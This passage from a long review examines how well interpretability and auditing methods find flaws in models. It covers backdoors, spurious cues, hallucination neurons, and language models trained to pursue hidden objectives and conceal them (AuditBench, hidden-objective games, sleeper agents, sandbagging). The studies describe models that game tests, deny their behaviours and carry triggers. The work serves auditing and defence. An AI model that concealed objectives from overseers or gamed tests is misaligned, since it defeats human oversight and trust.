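Here *p* is the neuron's activation on a patch, *a* is the head's attention to that patch, and *w* is the neuron's output vector. The matrix *W* is the transformation the head applies to its input, and *P* maps the result into the space where CLIP compares images with text. If *p* is 3 and *a* is 0.2, that patch adds 0.6 times the fixed vector *P W w*.

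To compare this with ordinary ablation, the researchers took all the neurons in layer 9 and replaced their effects with averages. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, and also how well a single direction could describe each neuron's effect:

| What the researchers averaged out | Accuracy afterwards | Variation explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons' whole effect, with later layers free to respond | 52.3% | 11.0% |
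| The second-order effect only | 29.6% | 48.2% |

They attribute the smaller fall under ordinary ablation to self-repair. The 29.6% figure is better evidence of how much the intact model relies on layer 9, while the 52.3% figure is a better guide to what would happen if a developer deleted those neurons.

Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. The researchers checked this by averaging out each neuron's effects on all images except those where they were largest, which hardly changed accuracy. Averaging them out only on the 100 images where each neuron's effect was largest significantly reduced accuracy. If a neuron changes a score by 0.5 on 2% of images and by nothing on the rest, its average effect is 0.01, which an auditor could easily dismiss.

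Because the neurons' effects are in CLIP's shared space for images and text, the researchers could describe each neuron with words. One neuron pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". This suggests that adding the right objects to an image of a ship might make CLIP mistake the ship for a car.

Gandelsman and colleagues automated this search. For each pair of classes, they took these steps:

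1. They chose the 100 neurons from layers 8 to 10 that did most to separate the two classes.
2. They collected the 25 words that those neurons linked most strongly with the wrong class, after filtering out its synonyms.
3. They had a language model write scenes that combined the words with the correct object.
4. They had an image generator draw the scenes, then removed by hand any picture that showed the wrong object or lacked the right one.

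CLIP then classified each image as one of the two classes. The table gives the number of images out of 100 that it misclassified, averaged over three runs. For comparison, the researchers used random neurons, descriptions based on ordinary ablation, and words that CLIP's text encoder placed closest to the wrong class.

| Correct class and CLIP's mistake | Random neurons | Ordinary ablation | Similar words | Second-order effect |
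|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse, mistaken for automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| dog, mistaken for deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird, mistaken for frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship, mistaken for truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship, mistaken for automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order method succeeded about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 2% for the method that uses similar words, which doesn't require inspecting neurons. For birds and frogs, the difference between those two methods is smaller than the variation between runs. The ship and truck result is more convincing because none of the other methods produced any mistakes.

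These are real predictions because the researchers read the neurons first, said which objects should confuse CLIP, and then showed that they sometimes did. But CLIP got most of the images right, including 77% of the dogs. Some scenes also failed because the language model or image generator left out important objects. The experiment is weaker evidence of harm in actual use, since the researchers composed the scenes to cause errors and users' photographs may rarely contain such combinations of objects.

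### Deleting neurons that read text

If a flagged neuron causes failures, deleting it should prevent some of them. Hernandez and colleagues tried this on the classifier they had trained on ten ImageNet classes, using 1,000 pictures per class with the correct class name written on half of them. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with a random class name in the corner, compared with 69.9% on pictures without the misleading text.

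The researchers deleted each of the 300 neurons that MILAN's labels had linked to text separately, and measured its importance by the loss of accuracy on ordinary validation pictures. They then deleted these neurons cumulatively, starting with the least important. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, to 63.7%, which recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost on those pictures. When they ignored the labels and deleted neurons from the whole network in order of importance, accuracy rose by less than one point, so the labels helped them choose which neurons to delete.

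The 4.9-point gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points. An auditor who didn't know what the misleading inputs looked like could expect a gain closer to that.

The order of deletion may also have limited the gain. The validation pictures came from the training set, where half had the correct name in the corner. A neuron that did a lot to make the classifier rely on the text would have looked important on those pictures, so the researchers would have deleted it late or not at all. Ranking the neurons on pictures without text might have worked better.

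### The claimed hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported finding neurons in six open models that make the models state falsehoods. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured the length of each neuron's contribution as a share of the length of the whole MLP layer's output, focusing on the words that gave the answer.

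They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from these shares, using an L1 penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". There were very few of them, and the published proportion for Llama 3.1 8B works out at about nine.

On new trivia answers, half of them wrong, classifiers based on H-Neurons were right 70 to 84% of the time, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers based on the same number of random neurons. The advantage mostly carried over to medical questions and to questions about things that don't exist. One exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about non-existent things, where the H-Neuron classifier was right 43.1% of the time and the random-neuron classifier 50.6%.

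Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's objections and carry out harmful instructions. They concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, of which making up an answer is one example. The trend had exceptions, perhaps because tripling an activation can put the model in a state that doesn't normally occur. They also acknowledged that simply suppressing the neurons isn't enough to control the behaviour.

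Cavus, Sabu and colleagues later re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They tested two 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma on three sets of questions and replicated the detection result. On TriviaQA, a classifier using nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one 81% of the time.

The choice of neurons was less reliable. An L1 penalty is known to select arbitrarily between features that carry the same information. If two neurons always have the same activation, the penalty is the same whether one has a weight of 2 or each has a weight of 1, so small variations in the data can determine which neuron keeps a nonzero weight. Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a small set of neurons is responsible for a behaviour. Overlap here means the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least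 one.

| Check | Warning sign | Result for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the unselected neuron most correlated with each selected one. | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. | 19 of 22 did. |
| 2. Repeat the selection on at least five random resamples of the training data. | Average overlap is below 0.7. | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| 3. Select again with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over similar neurons. | The two methods agree on fewer than half the neurons. | 0 to 25% agreed. |
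| 4. Suppress and amplify the neurons, and do the same to random ones from the same layers. | The selected neurons have no more effect than the random ones. | Suppression lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. |
| 5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models. | Average overlap is close to zero. | No neuron appeared for all three datasets. |

Cavus and colleagues admit that the thresholds are rules of thumb, but Gemma failed the first three checks on every dataset, often by a wide margin.

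The evidence for the fourth check is weak, although it was counted as a success. Suppressing the flagged neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, but suppressing random neurons also lowered it, to 48.2%. More than half of the fall could therefore come from disturbing any neurons in those layers. The significance test compared suppressing the flagged neurons with leaving the model untouched, not with suppressing random neurons.

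The drop in accuracy after suppression is also hard to reconcile with the original claim, because suppressing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. Doubling the neurons' activations lowered accuracy slightly too, to 49.0%. One possible explanation is that the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that guessed less often would lose the points it had gained by guessing. Another is that both interventions made the model worse overall. Cavus and colleagues didn't test its general abilities afterwards and call such a test the most important follow-up.

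Other neurons would have worked as well, which matters a great deal to a developer who wants to remove the behaviour, because suppressing nine neurons leaves their close correlates in place. It matters much less to an auditor who only wants a warning that an answer may be false. The most promising single candidate is neuron 4146 in layer 16, though neither study ablated it by itself. It turned up for both trivia and medical questions in Gemma, and again in a version of the model trained for medicine.

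## How often inspection finds problems planted on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real model, so if an inspector reports 12 problems, there is no way to calculate what share of the flaws they found. Researchers therefore plant problems in a model without telling the inspectors what they are, then score the inspectors on the share they find.

The share of planted flaws that inspectors find means little without a comparison. Finding half of them by looking inside a model favours inspection only if people who just talk to the model find fewer. Inspectors should also examine some models with no planted flaws, because a method that flags everything would find every planted flaw.

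### Spurious cues that nobody mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of a model's decisions can reveal a cue that the inspector doesn't already suspect. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For some classifiers, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class.

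To confirm that a classifier relied on its cue, the researchers took pictures that lacked the cue and that the classifier had put in other classes. They added the cue and counted how many pictures the classifier then moved to the cue's class. If it moved 90 out of 100, it scored 0.9. They considered a classifier flawed if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

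They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that matter most to a decision.
- TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the inspector supplies, such as stripes.
- Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a decision.

None of these methods labels neurons, but they have the same difficulty as searching neuron labels for keywords. TCAV, for example, can test only the concepts that someone thinks of.

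When the inspected picture contained the hospital tag, heat maps from flawed classifiers highlighted it, but heat maps from sound classifiers often did too. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to a map marking only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. An inspector who trusted the heat maps could have wrongly concluded that a sound classifier relied on the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect with heat maps or TCAV even when the researchers tested for it directly.

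Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. A control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
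|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed classifier. The heat maps and TCAV helped somewhat, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3 while the sound classifier's rating stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a release. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the flawed classifier a low rating. The control group still gave it a 4 when warned.

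*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on cues the inspector doesn't know about, and argues that some types may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success, since an explanation can differ measurably between sound and flawed models without a person noticing or understanding the difference.

### Hidden triggers in an image classifier

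Explanations of ordinary pictures can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of them. *Feature synthesis* avoids this problem by constructing new pictures that push the model towards a chosen answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested nine such tools on an ImageNet classifier in which they had planted 12 backdoors. They used three kinds of trigger, with four backdoors of each kind:

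| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted on the picture | a smiley emoji makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
| A change of style | the texture of elephant skin makes any picture "ice cream" | 82 to 100% |
| A real object in the scene | a fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

The researchers altered about one training picture in 3,000 for each patch or style trigger, and one in 1,500 for each object trigger. The classifier's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, which a tester might well have missed.

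Each tool made 100 pictures for each backdoor, and the researchers kept the best ten. They showed each tool's pictures to a different group of 100 people, who tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools, so 1,000 people took part. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With any single tool, people picked the right trigger no more than 50% of the time on average, and no tool generally worked for the style triggers. Combining all nine tools gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

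Even a score of 50% would overstate how often people recognised the trigger. If those who didn't recognise it guessed at random among the eight options, only about 43% would have recognised it. The test also gave people help that an auditor wouldn't have. The correct trigger was always among the options, and the tools targeted the class that the backdoor produced. An auditor who didn't know which of the 1,000 classes to suspect would have to make and look through pictures for all of them, which is 10,000 pictures at ten per class.

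One part of the experiment tested neuron inspection directly. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the output, one at a time, and found the ten that most raised the score of the backdoor's class. They then made synthetic pictures for those ten neurons, but these helped people less than pictures made for the class's own output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because a network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across several neurons, and because many neurons that contribute to a class have nothing to do with the trigger.

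This is a poor result for neuron inspection, but it is also a test of feature visualisation, which has other weaknesses. Real exemplars might have worked better if the inspectors had had pictures containing the triggers, but having such pictures doesn't guarantee success. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave 16 attribution tools pictures containing a patch trigger, and most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating the patch.

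### Four teams and one hidden objective

Inspectors of language models have to find behaviours that are harder to put in a list of eight. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the systems that grade a model's replies during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

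Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the teams identified the objective by inspecting active SAE features, but also describe SAEs as only one of several techniques in the game, so the number of successful teams doesn't measure how much the SAE features added.

Four attempts is also a very small sample. With three successes, the true success rate for such teams could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams investigated the same model, so the game is weak evidence about other kinds of flaw. A team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, but Sheshadri and colleagues mention a later project that makes repeated trials possible by replacing the teams with AI agents on the same model. They also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to the model's replies alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately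 underperformed on tests.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else.

The researchers trained each behaviour into the model in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations in which the model shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker version of this training used only replies that didn't confess, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting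 them and two versions of the secrecy training produced 56 models.

The inspector was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in most configurations the agent had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

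| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | no | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose opening is fixed, with a helper model | no | 51.6% |
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | no | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

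The best tools used only the model's outputs. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, the five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, those five tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

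Sheshadri and colleagues call part of the problem a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. For example, one planted behaviour is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE found a strong hint, features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and failed to discover the cheating.

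The agent failed in other ways too. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple text-completion tool, the agent never used it, which explains why the helper model made such a difference. Noisy evidence also misled the agent. Under honesty steering, models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

SAEs helped a great deal in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when someone brought up specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about policy, which it would not otherwise have done, and advocates of inspection hope for this kind of help. However, two of the tools that only read outputs succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. The researchers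 had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so the SAE may do less well on a new model.

Units may still contain useful evidence despite the AuditBench results. The SAE tool showed the agent only features active on 50 general questions, so it could have missed behaviours that depend on a particular subject. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might also have used the evidence better. But on these results, an organisation choosing tools now would do better with varied prompting.

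AuditBench measures only recall. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and an agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An auditor who made ten guesses about every model would have to check each one, including those about models with nothing wrong.

### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

The SAEs in AuditBench came from an outside supplier, and the agent used them without comparing the model to its original version. Shone and Dunlap tried a different approach in the second part of their work on neurons. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They applied this to models with three kinds of planted problem:

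- backdoors;
- *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs through signals hidden in the data.

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some of Shone and Dunlap's methods find these behaviours from the weights. This matters most for backdoors, because an inspector doesn't need to know the trigger or run any text that contains it. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If that holds generally, an auditor could label the base model's neurons once and use the labels for many products built on it.

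The neuron detectors for harmful text generally beat keyword search and searches for similar meanings, but they usually lose to trained classifiers. They are most useful when an auditor can describe a problem but has no labelled examples of it. An agent or a simple similarity search picks the neurons for a given subject, so the detectors don't help with a flaw that nobody has thought of.

Shone and Dunlap also inspected the neurons of public models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models score lower on questions about the subject, so a behavioural test would suggest that the training had worked. But most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. This supports inspection more strongly than another detection score would, because the behavioural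 result was misleading.

### Models that someone has tampered with

A *sleeper agent* is a model that behaves normally until its trigger appears. An attacker who can edit a model's weights can create one without training it. Microsoft warned in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) that a backdoor can sit in fewer than ten neurons.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues report in *Lazare, veni foras* that detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the altered models in the test set and 9.7% of the sound ones. The detectors had no untouched copy of the model for comparison, which is realistic because someone who downloads a model may not have a trustworthy original.

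How useful an alarm is depends on how common tampering is. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is altered and an organisation scans 100,000 of them:

| | Altered | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 91 | 9,690 |
| Passed | 9 | 90,210 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Of the 9,781 alarms, 91 (0.9%) are real. The same arithmetic explains why a list of flagged neurons contains mostly harmless ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the detectors would have to flag only about one sound model in 1,100.

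The scan is still useful. A flagged model is about nine times as likely to be altered as one chosen at random, and passing the scan lowers a model's risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500. If an organisation already had reason to put the risk at one in ten, just over half of the alarms would be real. A company that checks 20 sound models a year should expect about two false alarms, few enough to investigate. A website that hosts hundreds of thousands of models would need a far more selective second test.

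The 91.4% applies to the kind of tampering the researchers tested. An attacker who knew how the detectors worked might avoid them, and a backdoor that came from training could look quite different in the weights.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published nine months earlier, presented a scanner for backdoors introduced during training. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 models without backdoors. That is too few models to show that the scanner improves on 9.7%, because its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner also looks for fixed triggers, so a trigger that varies with the context would be harder to find.

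### Whether planted problems are easier to find than natural ones

The results so far differ greatly, and they don't share a scale:

| Study | Planted problem | Inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | a spurious cue in a dog classifier | people with explanations but no warning | median rating of 3 out of 5 for the flawed model, compared with 4 without explanations |
| Casper and colleagues | 12 backdoors in an image classifier | people with synthetic pictures | 50% at most with any one tool, compared with 12.5% for guessing |
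| Marks and colleagues | one hidden objective | four teams with several techniques, including SAEs | three teams found it |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours in 56 language models | an AI agent | 35.5% with chat alone, up to 58.0% with tools that read outputs, little gain from SAEs |
| Shone and Dunlap | backdoors and other trained behaviours | an auditor comparing neurons with the base model's | the comparison helped find hidden behaviours |
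| Zeng and colleagues | altered weights | detectors built by AI agents | 91.4% found, with 9.7% false alarms |

All of these figures may overestimate how often inspection finds natural flaws. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response, so real debugging may be much harder. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models, noting that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small and fairly readable part of what the model represents, while a flaw that develops throughout training may be more spread out.

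AuditBench contains some evidence that the way a behaviour is planted affects how often the agent finds it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviours from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training.

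Szablewski and colleagues trained three harmless quirks into small models of about a billion parameters. The quirks were stating false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a version might be easier to inspect just because its quirk was stronger.

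The most realistic of the seven methods changed part of the data in the model's ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones. The other methods added the quirk after this training. The researchers also made "students", models from a different family that learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it.

One of their inspection tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second language model, which didn't know the quirk, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers:

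| How the model acquired the quirk | Success with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Average over the directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Directly, during ordinary preference training | 10.8% |
| Average over the students | 16.3% |
| By imitating a model that had extra preference training | 6.0% |

Although the quirks were about equally strong, the success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted them. Quirks planted with the realistic method were usually among the hardest to find, though one was an exception when the researchers used the logit lens. They also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they found so little valid signal.

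One explanation for the difference is that the extra training data has an unnatural style, and the inspection tools partly detect that style. A student model doesn't inherit the style because it learns the quirk from another model's ordinary replies. If this is right, some successes on planted problems come from detecting signs of planting, which wouldn't help find a natural flaw.

Simply diluting the training data doesn't solve the problem. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in the other four. Their tools worked best when given a version of the model without the quirk for comparison, which the auditor of a new frontier model may not have. They expect flaws from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find, but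 they haven't tested this. Their models were too small for sophisticated misbehaviour, and an AI company's largest model might represent a dangerous tendency more clearly than a small model represents a quirk such as a preference for pasta.

Planted problems may be harder to find than natural ones in some respects. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, unlike models with ordinary biases. A planted trigger may also be absent from the inspector's data, whereas a natural spurious cue, such as the fingers in photographs of fish, is often in the training pictures and therefore in the exemplars.

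An inspector of a real model also doesn't have to find one particular flaw. Suppose that a model has 20 serious flaws and that inspection has an independent 5% chance of finding each. The inspector has a 64% chance of finding at least one, but on average will miss 19 of the 20.

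## What inspection has found in real models

Inspectors have also found flaws that nobody planted. The best-documented are shortcuts in image classifiers, where inspection revealed errors that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. With language models, people have usually noticed a failure first and then looked inside the model for its cause, which can help a developer fix the model but doesn't predict the failure.

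### Shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for neurons that respond to something other than the object a classifier is supposed to recognise. They inspected a version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that was trained to be robust, meaning that it keeps its answer when someone makes small, misleading changes to a picture. People tend to find the neurons in robust networks easier to interpret.

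The layer before the output has 2,048 neurons. With 1,000 classes, that makes about two million pairs of a neuron and a class, far too many to inspect. Singla and Feizi ranked them by a simple measure:

importance = average activation on pictures the network assigns to the class × the neuron's weight for that class

A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 has an importance of 0.8. The researchers took the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes and paid online workers to judge the resulting 1,160 class-neuron pairs. The workers saw the five pictures that activated the neuron most, heat maps of where it was active, and altered pictures that activated it more strongly. A pair counted as spurious if most of its five judges thought the neuron responded to the background or to a separate object.

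Workers judged 160 class-neuron pairs (13.8%) to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such pair. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 pairs to be spurious, affecting 357 classes.

One neuron in the larger study seems to respond to mountains. Mountains are reasonable evidence for a volcano or a valley, but the network also uses the neuron to recognise marmots, alpine ibexes and skis. An auditor searching the labels for problems would have no reason to flag "mountain". Finding the flaw requires comparing the label with the classes the neuron supports.

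To find out whether the cues affected an ordinary classifier, Singla and Feizi added noise to the part of each picture where the neuron was active, keeping it weak enough that a person could still see what was there. The classifier, a standard ResNet-50, was recognising drakes (male ducks) mainly by their surroundings. Without the noise, it recognised them 95.4% of the time. Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

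Drakes were an extreme case, but in 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious cue lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some part of the object. The researchers ran this test on training pictures, so it shows what the classifier relied on in familiar pictures but doesn't measure how often it would fail on new ones. They also warn that the method may not detect cues such as race or gender, which have no clear location in a picture for a heat map to mark.

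### Confirming the shortcuts on new photographs

A cue can influence a classifier without causing errors, because it may only add confidence to a prediction that the object already supports. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore called a cue harmful only if it could make the classifier predict the class when the object was absent.

They inspected combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For each class, they calculated how much every neuron contributed to the class's score, then found the directions along which those contributions varied most among the class's training pictures. Suppose, in an invented example, that two neurons contribute 2 and 1 more than usual to the score for "hummingbird", and that the two directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Each direction's contribution is the picture's position along it multiplied by the sum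 of the direction's entries:

(0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) × (0.8 + 0.6) = 3.08

(0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1) × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.08

The two add up to 3, which is exactly how much the neurons raised the score. An inspector who finds a direction for bird feeders can therefore calculate how much it adds to the score for "hummingbird".

Neuhaus and colleagues made a synthetic picture for each of the leading directions and kept the ten directions per class whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to that class. One researcher reviewed all 10,000 in about 13 hours, and a second person checked every direction the first had marked as spurious. They agreed that 322 directions, in 233 classes, were spurious. That is 3.2%, compared with 12.6% in the single-neuron studies, but Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter criterion.

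Researchers then searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for ones that contained a cue but not the object. Four classifiers all identified graffiti as freight cars, bird feeders as hummingbirds and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Even a feeder with bees on it was classified as "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the classes. An accuracy test on ImageNet wouldn't reveal the problem with feeders, because they appear in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and in no other class.

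The researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 of the cues and measured how well a classifier could tell them from real pictures of the class. A score of 0.63 means that a photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a photograph of a feeder without one 63% of the time. A perfect classifier would score 1. They also tried a correction that removes whatever the spurious directions add to a class's score, without retraining the network.

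| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average score on the 100 cues | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L, first trained on a larger dataset | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The collection shows that the mistakes happen on real photographs, but these scores don't give the rate of false detections in everyday use. The researchers included a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already made the mistake, so the collection's pictures are unusually misleading.

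Both teams inspected a robust network, but the cues also misled ordinary classifiers that nobody had inspected. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the training data. This helps auditors, because inspecting one model can produce correct predictions about others trained on the same pictures. However, these results don't show that any particular neuron in the ordinary classifiers causes the errors.

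The hummingbird case is evidence against inspecting neurons one at a time. Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to the robust network that Singla and colleagues had used. The top five neurons for "hummingbird" responded to similar pictures, and none revealed the feeder. The earlier team's search had also missed the cues for freight cars and koalas. Inspecting more neurons might have helped, because Singla and Feizi found more spurious neurons at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks.

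### Automating the search

A more recent method is meant to find shortcuts without a person judging each one. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used a cross-layer transcoder, a second model that imitates a network's MLP layers with a small number of active features. Each feature can contribute to several later layers, and the transcoder's weights show how strongly one feature promotes another.

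For each class, the method picks the feature with the most influence on the answer and examines the features that feed into it. It flags those that connect strongly to it but are rarely active in pictures of the class. A strongly connected wheel feature would pass as a sound basis for recognising freight cars, since wheels appear in most of the pictures. A graffiti feature would be flagged because many freight cars have no graffiti.

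In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car" and bird feeders as a shortcut for "hummingbird". Chen and colleagues present both examples as agreeing with earlier work, so the examples show that the method can recover known shortcuts, not that it finds new ones. The researchers also acknowledge that a person still has to interpret the features. The computer can flag feature 412, but someone must look at its exemplars and recognise graffiti.

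The rule has a more serious weakness when a shortcut nearly always accompanies the object. If most photographs of drakes show water, a water feature will have a strong connection and appear often, so the method will classify it as sound. Chen and colleagues combined three datasets to make their pictures of each class more varied, but this wouldn't help much if all three showed drakes on water.

### Tracing known failures to neurons

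Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce investigated this in 2024 using neuron labels produced by Choi and colleagues. The active neurons included groups labelled as responding to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Bible verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, just as September 11 comes after September 8. When the researchers suppressed the Bible neurons, the model gave the right answer.

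The labels suggested an explanation that few people would have thought of, and suppressing the neurons supported it. But users already knew about the error, so inspecting the neurons didn't predict it. The labels may also describe the cause too narrowly. Software versions are ordered like verses, with 9.11 after 9.8, so the neurons could reflect a more general tendency to treat the digits after the point as a whole number.

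*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) gives a different account of the same error in the same model. The model made the error in chat and question-and-answer formats but not in a simpler format. Sandoval traced it to the attention heads in layer 10 and found that intervening on any eight or more of the even-numbered heads fixed it, but intervening on seven or fewer did not. The layer has 16 even-numbered heads, so there are 12,870 ways to choose eight of them.

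Both accounts could be right, because changing a model in different places can correct the same answer. That is a reason not to call either set of components "the cause". As with the so-called hallucination neurons, an experiment that works with one set doesn't rule out others.

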